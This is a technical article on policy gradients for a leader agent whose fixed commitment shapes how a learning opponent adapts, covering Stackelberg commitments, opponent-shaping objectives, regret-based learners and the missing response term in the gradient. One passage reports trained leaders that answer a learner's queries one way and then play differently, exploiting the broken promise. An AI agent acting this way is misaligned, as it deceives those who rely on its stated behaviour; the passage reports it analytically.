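# Policy gradients for a commitment that shapes how other agents learn, and credit assignment across episodes

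## Learning from reward, and committing before another agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Policy-gradient algorithms do this by adjusting a set of numbers that define the agent's behaviour. They repeatedly estimate which small change to those numbers would raise the average reward, then make that change. The standard theory assumes that the agent's environment follows fixed rules, which is no longer true when the environment includes other agents that are also learning. If an agent commits to one way of playing over many games, it will change what the others learn to do, and their new behaviour will change the reward it receives.

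*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Brero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an e-commerce platform. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent observes only part of the state.) The platform fixes its rules for fees, display order and search rankings. Sellers, whose pricing software may itself be a reinforcement learner, then adapt to those rules. To improve the rules by gradient ascent, the platform has to estimate how changing them affects both its income from sellers as they now behave and what the sellers will learn.

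### The gradient of an expected return

A *policy* is a rule that turns what an agent has observed into probabilities over its next action. The notation $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ stands for the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, where $\theta$ is the list of *parameters*: the weights of a neural network, say, or just five numbers in the example further down. An *episode* is one complete play of the game. If $\tau$ is the record of an episode and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the rewards in it, the *return* is

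$$R(\tau) = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

where the *discount* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent wants to maximise the average return, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$.

The awkward thing is that $\theta$ appears nowhere in the rewards. It affects only how likely each episode is. The textbook derivation, as in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), therefore starts from the probability of an episode, which is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's reactions:

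$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_k \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\, P(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k).$$

For any positive function, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. Applying this to the average return gives

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau \nabla p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_k \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\Big].$$

In the last step, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms $P$ drop out of the derivative because they do not contain $\theta$. An agent can therefore estimate the gradient without a model of its environment. It plays some episodes, multiplies each return by the derivative of the log-probability of the actions taken, and averages the results. This is the *score-function estimator*, and the algorithm that uses this estimate for gradient ascent is REINFORCE, which Williams published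 in 1992. Actions that preceded high returns become more likely. A common refinement credits each action only with the rewards that came after it, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards.

The cancellation of $P$ is valid only if the environment's reactions to a given action do not depend on $\theta$. If the environment includes another agent that has spent the last hundred games learning from $\pi_\theta$, that agent's reactions do depend on $\theta$, and this dependence causes much of the later difficulty.

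The estimator is correct on average but noisy. Suppose an agent picks one of two actions with equal probability, where the first gives a return of 101 and the second gives 100, and a single parameter (the log-odds of the first action) controls the choice. The score is then $+\tfrac12$ after the first action and $-\tfrac12$ after the second. The gradient estimate from a single sample is either $+50.5$ or $-50$, while the true gradient is $0.25$. Subtracting a constant *baseline* of 100.5 from the return makes both estimates exactly $0.25$.

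That this does no harm to the average follows from the fact that probabilities sum to one. For any $b$ that does not depend on the action,

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the baseline may even be random, as long as it is independent of the sampled action given the situation. They study language model training, where a popular baseline is the mean reward of the other answers the model sampled for the same prompt. The baseline is often a second learned function that predicts the return from the current situation.

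### A second agent that learns

Now suppose the game has two agents. The *leader*, with parameters $\theta$, is the agent whose policy we want to optimise, taking into account its effect on the other agent. The *learner*, with parameters $\phi$, updates its policy from play against the leader. Papers also call the leader a shaper or meta-agent, and the learner a follower, opponent or co-player. Each agent's expected return depends on both sets of parameters, so we write $J^1(\theta,\phi)$ for the leader's return and $J^2(\theta,\phi)$ for the learner's.

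The simplest learner is the *naive learner*. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, define it as an agent that climbs the gradient of its own return with the other agent's policy held at its current value:

$$\phi_{i+1} = \phi_i + \eta\,\nabla_\phi J^2(\theta, \phi_i),$$

with $\eta$ the step size. It treats the leader as a fixed part of the world, like the walls of a maze. Nothing in the update refers to how the leader might change, or why.

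The leader's environment changes as the learner updates $\phi$. If the leader plays the same $\theta$ in the first and fifteenth episodes, its returns will differ because $\phi$ has changed. Some of that change comes from the learner's starting point and random choices, and the rest comes from the leader's behavior. As Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, an agent's actions enter the observation histories from which the others compute their updates. A leader that retaliates against every unfriendly move gives the learner different data from a leader that doesn't retaliate, so the learner updates differently.

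The leader updates less often than the learner. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), whose players are language models, a naive learner updates after each episode, while the leader updates only after several learner updates. The sequence of episodes between two leader updates is a *trial*, also called a meta-episode or lifetime.

A learner needs data from more than one episode to make a sensible update, so it usually plays many copies of the same episode in parallel, called the *inner batch*, and averages over them. Foerster and colleagues note that such batches arise naturally when policies learn from real-world data. For example, a carmaker might collect driving records from its whole fleet, retrain the policy, and send the new version to every car.

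In the prisoner's-dilemma experiments of Meulemans and colleagues, an episode lasts 10 rounds. The leader and learner play 16 games in parallel, with the same two policies but separate random draws. The learner then updates its policy from all 16 games, and the games restart with the leader facing the changed learner. A trial consists of 20 episodes, which is 200 rounds in each of the 16 parallel games and 3,200 in total. The learner's policy changes 19 times between the first episode and the last. The leader collects 128 trials, just over 400,000 rounds, before it adjusts its own parameters.

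The 16 games are independent only in the first episode. From the second onward, they share a learner that all 16 helped to train, so a leader's move in one game can alter its rewards in the other 15. The effect of any one move is small, because each of the learner's updates uses 160 rounds and the move belongs to only one of them.

The leader's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed throughout the trial, but its behaviour can change. In these experiments the leader is a recurrent network that takes in everything from the trial so far, so the same parameters can produce gentle play in early episodes and harsh play in late ones. The naive learner's network takes in only the current episode.

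### Why committing first can pay

A *commitment* is a policy that the leader holds fixed while the learner adapts. Economists have studied the value of commitments in a model that goes back to Stackelberg (1934), in which two firms sell the same good and choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm can commit to producing 6 before the other chooses, the other's best reply is 3, and the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9.

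The same thing happens in games with no market in them. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses this one, where the first number in each cell goes to the row player and the second to the column player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up earns the row player one point more than Down, whatever the column player does. So in simultaneous play the row player chooses Up, the column player chooses Left, and both get 1. But if the row player first commits to Down, the column player does better by switching to Right, so the row player gets 2.

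This works only if the commitment is binding and the other player observes it. A promise to play Down is not enough, because once the column player had chosen Right, the row player would want to switch to Up and collect 3. A column player who foresees this stays with Left.

A random commitment can do better still. If the row player commits to Down with probability 0.51 and Up with probability 0.49, Right is still the column player's better reply, with expected payoffs of 0.51 to 0.49, and the row player's average rises to $0.49 \times 3 + 0.51 \times 2 = 2.49$. Lowering the probability of Down toward 0.5 brings her average as close to 2.5 as she likes. The column player must see the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If he saw the result, she could get no more than 2.

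Stackelberg's follower observes the leader's commitment and plays the best reply, but a follower that learns discovers the commitment by playing against it and may settle on a worse reply. Gerstgrasser and colleagues allow for this by defining the follower's *response* as any rule that assigns to each leader policy a probability distribution over follower policies. The rule need not produce an equilibrium. In one of their examples, the follower tries a list of candidate policies in turn and keeps whichever earned the most.

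The best commitment depends on how the follower reaches its response, even in Conitzer's small table. Let the column player be a naive learner that plays Right with probability $q$, and let $p$ be the leader's probability of playing Down. The learner's gradient with respect to the log-odds of Right is $q(1-q)(2p-1)$, which is fifty times as large at $p = 1$ as at $p = 0.51$. So a gradient learner learns almost nothing in twenty updates when the leader commits to $p = 0.51$, which is nearly ideal against a perfect reasoner. A leader with a short trial would do better by always playing Down.

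### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the work on shaping other agents' learning tests its methods on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and it will serve as the running example. In each round two players choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues use, a round pays:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

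With these payoffs, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2, whatever the other does. In a single round, each player therefore defects and both get 0, although both would get 1 if they cooperated. When the game is repeated, a player can make its next move depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's previous move, is an equilibrium when both players use it and care enough about the future. Defecting forever is also an equilibrium. There are infinitely many others, with very different payoffs.

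A policy that remembers one round consists of five cooperation probabilities: one for the first round, and one for each possible outcome of the previous round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first). In that order, unconditional defection is $(0,0,0,0,0)$ and tit-for-tat is $(1,1,0,1,0)$. Foerster and colleagues cite a proof by Press and Dyson that a player with a good one-round strategy can effectively force the game to be played as if both players had one round of memory, so limiting memory to one round is less restrictive than it seems.

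Such policies also allow exact calculation. Each outcome depends only on the one before, so play is a Markov chain with four states. If $M$ holds the probabilities of moving from one outcome to the next, $s_0$ the probabilities of the first outcome, and $r$ one player's payoffs in the four outcomes, that player's expected return is

$$J = r^\top (I - \gamma M)^{-1} s_0.$$

Researchers can differentiate this formula directly, without the noise that comes from sampling games. They can therefore study where an objective leads an agent that follows its exact gradient separately from the effects of sampling error, which is hard to do in larger environments.

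Two naive learners do badly together. Foerster and colleagues trained such pairs 50 times as a comparison for LOLA, their method of adding the learner's next update to the leader's gradient. The naive pairs averaged −1.98 per round by the end of training. The paper's payoffs are the ones above with 2 subtracted from each, so mutual defection is worth −2, and on the table's scale the learners earned 0.02 out of a possible 1. The average was the same with exact gradients as with sampled ones, so more data or a better baseline would not have helped.

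A short calculation suggests why. Suppose a player's own moves ignore history, and its partner cooperates with probability $p_C$ after the player cooperates and $p_D$ after it defects. Cooperating now lowers the player's immediate payoff by 1 but raises the partner's chance of cooperating next round by $p_C - p_D$, which adds $2\gamma(p_C - p_D)$ to the player's expected discounted return. Cooperation therefore increases the return only if $p_C - p_D$ exceeds $1/(2\gamma)$, which is a little over one half at the discount of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues used. Two probabilities drawn at random meet this condition about one time in nine. Otherwise the gradient points towards defection. As the partner also becomes more likely to defect whatever the player does, $p_C$ and $p_D$ both approach zero, which weakens the incentive to cooperate.

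This process usually ends in defection, but not always. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which learning agents, including gradient-based ones, frequently failed to cooperate. It then studies a population of selfish gradient learners whose policies depend on the other player's last move. With the payoffs and the selfish objective unchanged, differences in learning rate between individuals can decide whether the population ends in unconditional defection or in stable cooperation close to the social optimum.

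## What a committed agent is trying to maximise

The learner's policy changes during a trial, so the leader plays against a series of policies, from the learner's initial policy to its final one. "The leader's return" is ambiguous until we specify which of these policies count. Researchers have used at least three definitions, and a commitment that is best under one can be poor under another.

### Three objectives

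The *return against the finished response* counts only play that happens after the learner has stopped adapting. Write $\mathcal{B}(\cdot \mid \theta)$ for the distribution over policies that the learner may reach when it adapts to $\theta$. Then

$$J_{\text{fin}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi^* \sim \mathcal{B}(\cdot \mid \theta)}\big[J^1(\theta, \phi^*)\big].$$

Gerstgrasser and colleagues use this objective. They draw one response, freeze it, and score the leader in a fresh game against it.

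The *summed return* counts every episode of the trial, including the early ones in which the learner has barely begun to adapt. For a naive learner and a trial of $M$ episodes,

$$J_{\text{sum}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M} J^1(\theta, \phi_m)\right],$$

where $\phi_m$ holds the learner's parameters in episode $m$ and the expectation averages over its possible starting points. Meulemans and colleagues maximise a return of this kind.

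The *look-ahead return* starts from the learner's present parameters $\phi$ and counts play after $K$ updates that the leader simulates:

$$J_{\text{look}}(\theta; \phi) = J^1\Big(\theta,\ \phi + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k\Big), \qquad \Delta_k = \eta\,\nabla_\phi J^2\Big(\theta,\ \phi + \sum_{j<k}\Delta_j\Big).$$

The original LOLA sets $K = 1$. The leader takes one gradient step on this objective and then recomputes it from the learner's current policy, so the objective changes during training.

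If the learner converges to the same policy from every starting point, the three objectives agree in the limit: $J_{\text{look}}$ approaches $J_{\text{fin}}$ as $K$ grows, and so does $J_{\text{sum}}/M$ as $M$ grows. Real trials can be far too short for that. Take this game, in which the leader chooses the row and a mismatch costs the leader $c$:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 0.001 | −c, 0 |
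| **B** | −c, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both players want to match, but the leader would rather match on A and the learner on B. Suppose the leader can commit to always playing A or to always playing B. The learner is a naive learner that starts at even odds and adjusts its log-odds with a step size of 1, and a trial lasts 20 episodes. The leader's returns are:

| | Always A, c = 1 | Always B, c = 1 | Always A, c = 5 | Always B, c = 5 |
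|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished response (learner converges) | **2** | 1 | **2** | 1 |
| After one anticipated update | **0.50** | 0.24 | −1.50 | **−1.27** |
| Sum over 20 episodes | 10.0 | **15.3** | −29.9 | **5.8** |

A is the better commitment against the finished response in both games, and B has the higher sum in both. The look-ahead return favours A when the penalty for a mismatch is small and B when it is large. So any two of the three objectives rank A and B differently in at least one game.

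The cause is the learner's payoff of 0.001 for matching on A. This payoff makes A the learner's best reply when the leader plays A, but it also makes the learner's gradient 2,000 times smaller than it would be if the leader played B. Against a leader that always plays A, the learner needs about 13,000 updates before it plays A 90% of the time. With $c = 5$, the trial would have to last roughly 28,000 episodes before A earned the larger sum.

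### Whether reward earned during learning should count

Gerstgrasser and colleagues built this game to test what happens when a leader that is supposed to maximise $J_{\text{fin}}$ also receives reward while the learner is adapting. Their learner used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. It adapted for ten episodes, and then the two agents played one final game. They trained 25 leaders on reward from the final game only and another 25 on reward from the final game and the ten learning episodes, and scored all of them on the final game alone.

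When leaders were rewarded only for the final game, all 25 reached the payoff of 2, whether the penalty for a mismatch was 0 or 5. When the reward also included the learning episodes, 5 of 25 reached 2 and the other 20 got 1 if there was no mismatch penalty, and none reached 2 if the penalty was 5.

The result with the penalty fits the arithmetic above. The result without it is harder to interpret. All 25 runs used the same game and objective, so an exact optimiser would have got the same payoff every time. The split of 5 to 20 suggests that the extra reward made training harder as well as changing the best answer. The leader in this experiment was a Q-learner, so the numbers may not carry over to policy gradients.

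The summed return is still a valid goal for a leader that cares about what happens while others learn, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues acknowledge. Scoring only what happens after learning can leave out a lot. In their model of an online marketplace, the simulated sellers stop learning only when their pricing rules have stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. The platform's score is the consumer surplus after that point, so it doesn't include anything consumers paid in those first 100,000 or more rounds.

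When the learners are people, the transition to their final behaviour may take up most of the interaction. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a rule for dividing a shared pot. Four players each receive an endowment and decide how much to put in, the pot is multiplied by 1.6, and the rule decides how much each player gets. They trained the rule to maximise the players' total welfare summed over ten learning steps, then tested it on 236 groups of people who played ten rounds for real money. It produced higher welfare than the standard rules they compared it with, such as equal division or shares proportional to contributions. The human data are somewhat messy, because random moves stood in for people who dropped out and the analysis discarded 39% of responses. But the objective fits the setting, because each person's bonus depended on earnings over the whole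 experiment, and a rule that produced generous contributions only by round 500 would not have helped anyone playing ten rounds.

The choice also matters in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues found that leaders trained on the summed return come close to the known *extortion* policies, which make cooperation worthwhile for the learner while the leader keeps the larger share of the gain. They didn't expect an exact match, partly because the known policies are optimal for the last episode, whereas their leaders also had to collect reward in the earlier episodes.

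### Commitments and policies that change during the trial

All three objectives so far hold $\theta$ fixed while the learner adapts. A leader could also change its policy from one episode to the next. Meulemans and colleagues, building on earlier work, write the general problem as

$$\max_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{m=m_0}^{M} J^1(\theta_m, \phi_m)\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the rule that sets the leader's policy $\theta_m$ in each episode and $m_0$ is the first episode that counts. Setting $m_0 = 1$ gives a summed return, and $m_0 = M$ counts only the last episode. They then sort existing methods by what $\mu$ may do.

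The simplest $\mu$ is a commitment that returns the same policy in every episode, and this is what Balaguer and colleagues train. In Meta-MAPG (Kim and colleagues, 2021), training chooses only the leader's policy for the first episode. After that the leader follows its own gradient, as the learner does, so it is committed only to its starting policy. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) allows the most freedom. Its $\mu$ is itself a trained policy, which can use the policies both agents have just played to choose the leader's next one. LOLA fits the same formula with $M = m_0 = 1$, except that it takes a single gradient step where the other methods try to solve the problem.

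The recurrent leaders described earlier don't fit this scheme neatly. They remember earlier episodes, so they can reply differently to the same opening moves in episodes 2 and 19. Such a leader has committed to a plan for the trial, but not to a single policy for the game, which would require the same action probabilities after the same moves in every episode.

Changes in the leader's behaviour are harmless if the objective is the summed return, because the leader collects whatever its changing behaviour earns. They can make the score meaningless under $J_{\text{fin}}$, because the learner adapts to one policy and the leader then plays another.

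Gerstgrasser and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a five-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator −3. Each player could see only the other's previous move. Before a game, the learner queried the leader for its move in the first round, after the learner cooperated, and after the learner defected. A network trained beforehand on all eight possible sets of answers then chose the learner's policy. Some leaders observed only the game situation, while others also observed a flag indicating whether they were answering a query or playing the game. The researchers trained 25 leaders at each of several learning rates.

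Every leader with the flag ended up earning 0 per round, and every leader without it earned −0.8. To earn 0, the leader has to defect in all five rounds while the learner cooperates in all five. The leader had given answers that made cooperation worthwhile for the learner, then ignored them. No single policy in this game can earn 0 against a learner that has understood it, because a learner facing constant defection does better by defecting.

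The lower score is what the leader earns when it keeps its commitment, so a designer who saw only the training curves would have picked the wrong leader. One commitment that earns −0.8 per round is tit-for-tat with a defection in the first round. The learner's best reply is to cooperate throughout, for a total of −7, because constant defection would give it −10. The leader then gets 0 once and −1 four times, an average of −0.8. The extra 0.8 per round in the higher score comes from breaking a promise, as the row player in Conitzer's table does by announcing Down and then playing Up.

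### Fixed commitments against learners with a regret guarantee

That kind of deception depends on the learner having stopped learning. Game theorists have studied whether a leader still gains by changing its policy when the learner keeps updating and has a *regret* guarantee. A learner's regret after $T$ rounds is the difference between what the best single action would have earned in hindsight and what the learner did earn. A *no-regret* learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than $T$, so its average regret per round goes to zero. The benchmark is the *Stackelberg value* $V$, which is what the best commitment earns per round from a learner that plays its exact best reply and breaks ties in the leader's favour. In Conitzer's table, $V$ is 2.5.

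Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a leader can get within any small margin of $V$ per round by holding one fixed policy, whichever no-regret algorithm the learner uses. The result assumes that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning never better than some mixture of the others. The proof shifts the commitment slightly so that the reply the leader wants becomes strictly best. In Conitzer's table, playing Down with probability 0.51 makes Right better than Left by 0.02 per round. Each round of Left adds 0.02 to the learner's regret, so a learner with total regret $R$ can play Left at most $50R$ times. Because $R$ grows more slowly than $T$, the share of rounds in which it plays Left tends to zero.

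They also found three situations in which the leader can't average more than $V$ in the long run, however it varies its play. The first is a constant-sum game, where every point the leader gains is one the learner loses. In the second, the learner has only two actions. This covers Conitzer's table but not the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the learner chooses among whole policies (32 deterministic ones even with one round of memory). In the third, the learner has *no swap regret*, a stronger guarantee explained below.

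Outside these cases a changing policy can do much better. Here is their example, with a specific number filled in:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would get 2 from Bottom and Right. But if it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives it more than 0 on average. So $V = 0$.

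Suppose the learner plays whichever action has the best running total, and the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first 500 rounds, the totals for Left, Middle and Right are 5, −500 and 0. The learner has been playing Left, and the leader has earned nothing. Once the leader switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead over Right within five rounds. Middle is now the best reply, but it starts from −500 and gains only one point per round, so it doesn't catch up until round 1,000. The learner therefore plays Right for 495 rounds, and the leader earns 990 in total, compared with roughly 0 from any fixed commitment.

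The learner's regret here is zero, because it earned 0 overall and the best single action in hindsight would also have earned 0. *Swap regret* is a stricter measure of how much the learner would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. Replacing Right with Middle would have gained one point in each of 495 rounds. A no-swap-regret learner keeps its swap regret small relative to $T$, which rules out this trick.

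The trick works on any *mean-based* learner, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well below another action's. Many standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which raises an action's probability exponentially with its total payoff. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) later showed that if any algorithm can incur swap regret $R$, there is some game in which a leader that knows the algorithm earns $R/2$ more than $V T$. Low swap regret is therefore necessary and sufficient to protect a learner in every ordinary two-player game. It isn't sufficient if the learner has private information, such as what an item is worth to it. A learner that keeps swap regret low separately for each possible valuation can still lose steadily, so the paper defines a stricter kind of regret that restores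 the cap.

So a fixed commitment is not always the best way to play against a learner, but it may still be the sensible choice because better sequences can be very hard to find. Deng and colleagues describe the search as a steering problem, in which the learner's position is its running totals and each move by the leader pushes them in some direction. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved that, for a broad class of mean-based learners, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to come within a certain fixed loss per round of the best sequence unless P = NP. This holds even when the algorithm knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. The best fixed commitment, by contrast, can be found by solving a handful of linear programs. Their theorem is about the worst case, with games that grow as the horizon does, so it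 doesn't rule out finding good sequences in games as small as the ones in this section.

Finding the best commitment can be hard too if the leader doesn't know the learner's payoffs. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite a 2023 result by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli that in some games a leader can find it in a reasonable number of rounds against no-swap-regret learners, but needs exponentially many against mean-based ones. To test a new policy on a mean-based learner, the leader must first play it long enough to outweigh the learner's history of earlier rounds.

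The value of switching also depends on when the game ends. In the example above, if the leader kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, the learner would move to Middle and the leader would lose 2 in every round from then on. An uncertain end date should therefore make switching less valuable, and *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) cites work on repeated contracts that found this. The paper itself deals with zero-sum games, where the leader's gain above $V T$ can't exceed the learner's regret. If the learner's step size shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, then under the paper's conditions a fixed strategy gains at most a constant amount over the whole game, while a suitable changing strategy gains an amount that grows like $\sqrt{T}$, though both gains go to zero per round.

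Most leaders in this literature face gradient learners, for which the theory is incomplete. The naive learner of the previous section has no regret guarantee when it adjusts log-odds, because its steps shrink as an action becomes rare and it can be very slow to return to that action. A better-behaved version adjusts the probabilities directly and moves them back into the valid range after each step. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list as an open question whether a leader can average more than $V$ even against that learner.

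## The term that an ordinary policy gradient leaves out

A leader's parameters affect its return in two ways: through its own play, and through what the learner learns from that play. In the simplest case the leader picks a number $x$, the learner answers with $r(x)$, and the leader's value is $f(x, r(x))$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{dx} f(x, r(x)) = \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}}_{\text{direct term}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial r}\, r'(x)}_{\text{response term}}.$$

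The *direct term* is the effect of changing $x$ while the learner's behaviour stays fixed. The *response term* is the effect of the resulting change in the learner's behaviour.

In Stackelberg's market, where the price is 12 minus total output, a leader producing $x$ faces the reply $r(x) = (12-x)/2$ and earns $x(12 - x - r(x))$. The two terms are then easy to calculate:

| Leader's output | Direct term | Response term | Full derivative | Leader's profit |
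|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | +2 | +2 | 16 |
| 5 | −1.5 | +2.5 | +1 | 17.5 |
| 6 | −3 | +3 | 0 | 18 |

A firm that followed only the direct term would cut its output from 6 to 4 and stop there, losing 2 in profit. Each firm also produces 4 when they choose simultaneously. The response term therefore distinguishes a leader from a player who moves at the same time as its opponent, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) puts it in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* When the payoff function is known, the partial derivatives of $f$ are easy to compute. *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* (2021) explains that $r'(x)$ is hard to compute because it requires knowing how the finished response would change with $x$.

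The formula also assumes that the response changes smoothly with the commitment, and a perfect best reply often doesn't. In Conitzer's table, let $p$ be the probability that the row player, who is the leader, commits to Down. The column player picks Left when $p$ is below one half and Right when it is above, so the leader earns $1-p$ below one half and $3-p$ above it. The slope is −1 on both sides, and the response term is zero everywhere except at the jump, which is worth 2 points, more than the leader can gain by moving along either slope. A leader that starts at $p = 0.9$ and follows the derivative improves from 2.1 to nearly 2.5, crosses one half, drops to about 0.5, and then climbs to 1 at $p = 0$, which is what it earns in simultaneous play. Garrido-Merchán plots the same game with 1 added to each of the leader's payoffs.

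A learner that sees only samples of the leader's play responds more smoothly. Raising $p$ slightly makes the learner slightly more likely to see Down, so the probability of each reply changes gradually.

### The same split for sampled play

Gerstgrasser and colleagues derive the split for a leader that estimates its gradient from sampled actions. They treat the learner's adaptation and the final game as one long episode. In the first $E$ steps, the learner chooses situations, observes the leader's actions in them, and works out a response. In the next $T$ steps, the leader plays the game against that response. The leader receives reward only during the game, and $R$ is its return there.

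The derivation assumes that $\theta$ stays fixed throughout the episode, that every action has positive probability, and that the leader draws a fresh action each time. It also assumes that the learner can observe the leader's actions but can't read $\theta$ itself. The probability of a complete record $\xi$, covering both phases, is then

$$p_\theta(\xi) = c(\xi) \prod_{k=1}^{E+T} \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k),$$

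where $c(\xi)$ collects everything the leader doesn't choose: the starting state, the game's transitions, and the learner's updates and random choices. The learner's updates depend on the actions it saw. Those actions are part of $\xi$, so $c(\xi)$ doesn't contain $\theta$. This restores the cancellation that fails when the leader treats a learning opponent as a fixed environment.

As in the ordinary policy gradient, differentiating the product gives the product times the sum of the scores $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$. Group the scores by phase: $S_{\text{learn}}$ is the sum over the $E$ actions the learner learned from, and $S_{\text{play}}$ is the sum over the $T$ actions in the game. Then

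$$\nabla p_\theta(\xi) = p_\theta(\xi)\,\big(S_{\text{learn}} + S_{\text{play}}\big).$$

Finally, the leader's objective is $J(\theta) = \sum_\xi p_\theta(\xi)\,R(\xi)$. The return from a given record doesn't depend on $\theta$, so differentiating the sum gives

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R\,S_{\text{play}}] + \mathbb{E}[R\,S_{\text{learn}}].$$

These are the direct and response terms again. To see this, write the objective as a sum over possible responses, $J(\theta) = \sum_\phi \mathcal{B}(\phi \mid \theta)\,J^1(\theta,\phi)$, and apply the product rule:

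$$\nabla J(\theta) = \underbrace{\sum_\phi \mathcal{B}(\phi\mid\theta)\,\nabla_\theta J^1(\theta,\phi)}_{\mathbb{E}[R\,S_{\text{play}}]} + \underbrace{\sum_\phi J^1(\theta,\phi)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{B}(\phi\mid\theta)}_{\mathbb{E}[R\,S_{\text{learn}}]}.$$

An ordinary policy gradient, computed from the final game alone, estimates only the first sum. This mistake is easy to make because the actions in the learning phase give the leader no reward, and there may be thousands of them for every action in the game, so discarding them seems like a harmless way to reduce computation.

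Researchers made a similar omission in single-agent meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent plays some episodes, updates its policy from them, and is scored on how well it plays afterwards. An early training objective gave the actions before the update no credit for the rewards after it. *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018) added the missing term, which rewards the agent for collecting data that leads to a good update, even if the data-collecting episodes earn little reward.

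### A game with one observed action

Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that the missing term can reverse the direction of the update. Their example is Conitzer's table with 1 subtracted from each of the leader's payoffs. Here, 1 stands for Down and Right, and 0 stands for Up and Left. If the leader plays $a$ and the learner plays $b$, the leader gets $2b - a$, and the learner gets 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. So playing 1 lowers the leader's payoff by one point, but the leader gains two points whenever the learner plays 1.

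The leader plays 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The learner observes one action $X$ drawn from this policy and copies it, which is the best reply to the only evidence it has. The leader then draws a fresh action $A$ from the same policy and receives $R = 2X - A$. Each draw equals 1 with probability $p$, so the leader's expected return is $2p - p = p$. The true derivative with respect to $p$ is therefore +1, and the leader should always play 1.

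The score of a draw with respect to $p$ is $1/p$ if the draw is 1 and $-1/(1-p)$ if it is 0. At $p = \tfrac12$ the scores are +2 and −2, and the four possible outcomes are equally likely:

| $X$ | $A$ | $R$ | $R$ × score of $A$ | $R$ × score of $X$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| **Average** | | | **−1** | **+2** | **+1** |

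The averages are the same at every $p$ between 0 and 1. Because $X$ and $A$ are independent, the product of $2X$ and the score of $A$ averages to zero, which leaves only the point lost by playing 1. The play-only estimate correctly measures this loss, which the leader takes by playing 1 once the learner has settled on its reply, but it gives no credit to the earlier draw from the same policy that earned the leader two points.

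Crediting each action only with the rewards that follow it doesn't restore the missing term. The earlier rewards that this rule leaves out contribute zero on average, so the expected update stays the same. The missing scores belong to actions that the play-only estimate drops. If the leader includes those actions, the rule correctly credits them with the whole return from the game, since all of it comes later.

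A baseline doesn't help either. Suppose a second network receives the learner's reply as input and predicts the return perfectly, as $2X - p$. Subtracting this prediction at $p = \tfrac12$ makes the play-only estimate exactly −1 in every episode, which removes all the noise but moves the leader in the wrong direction every time.

### Training with and without the missing term

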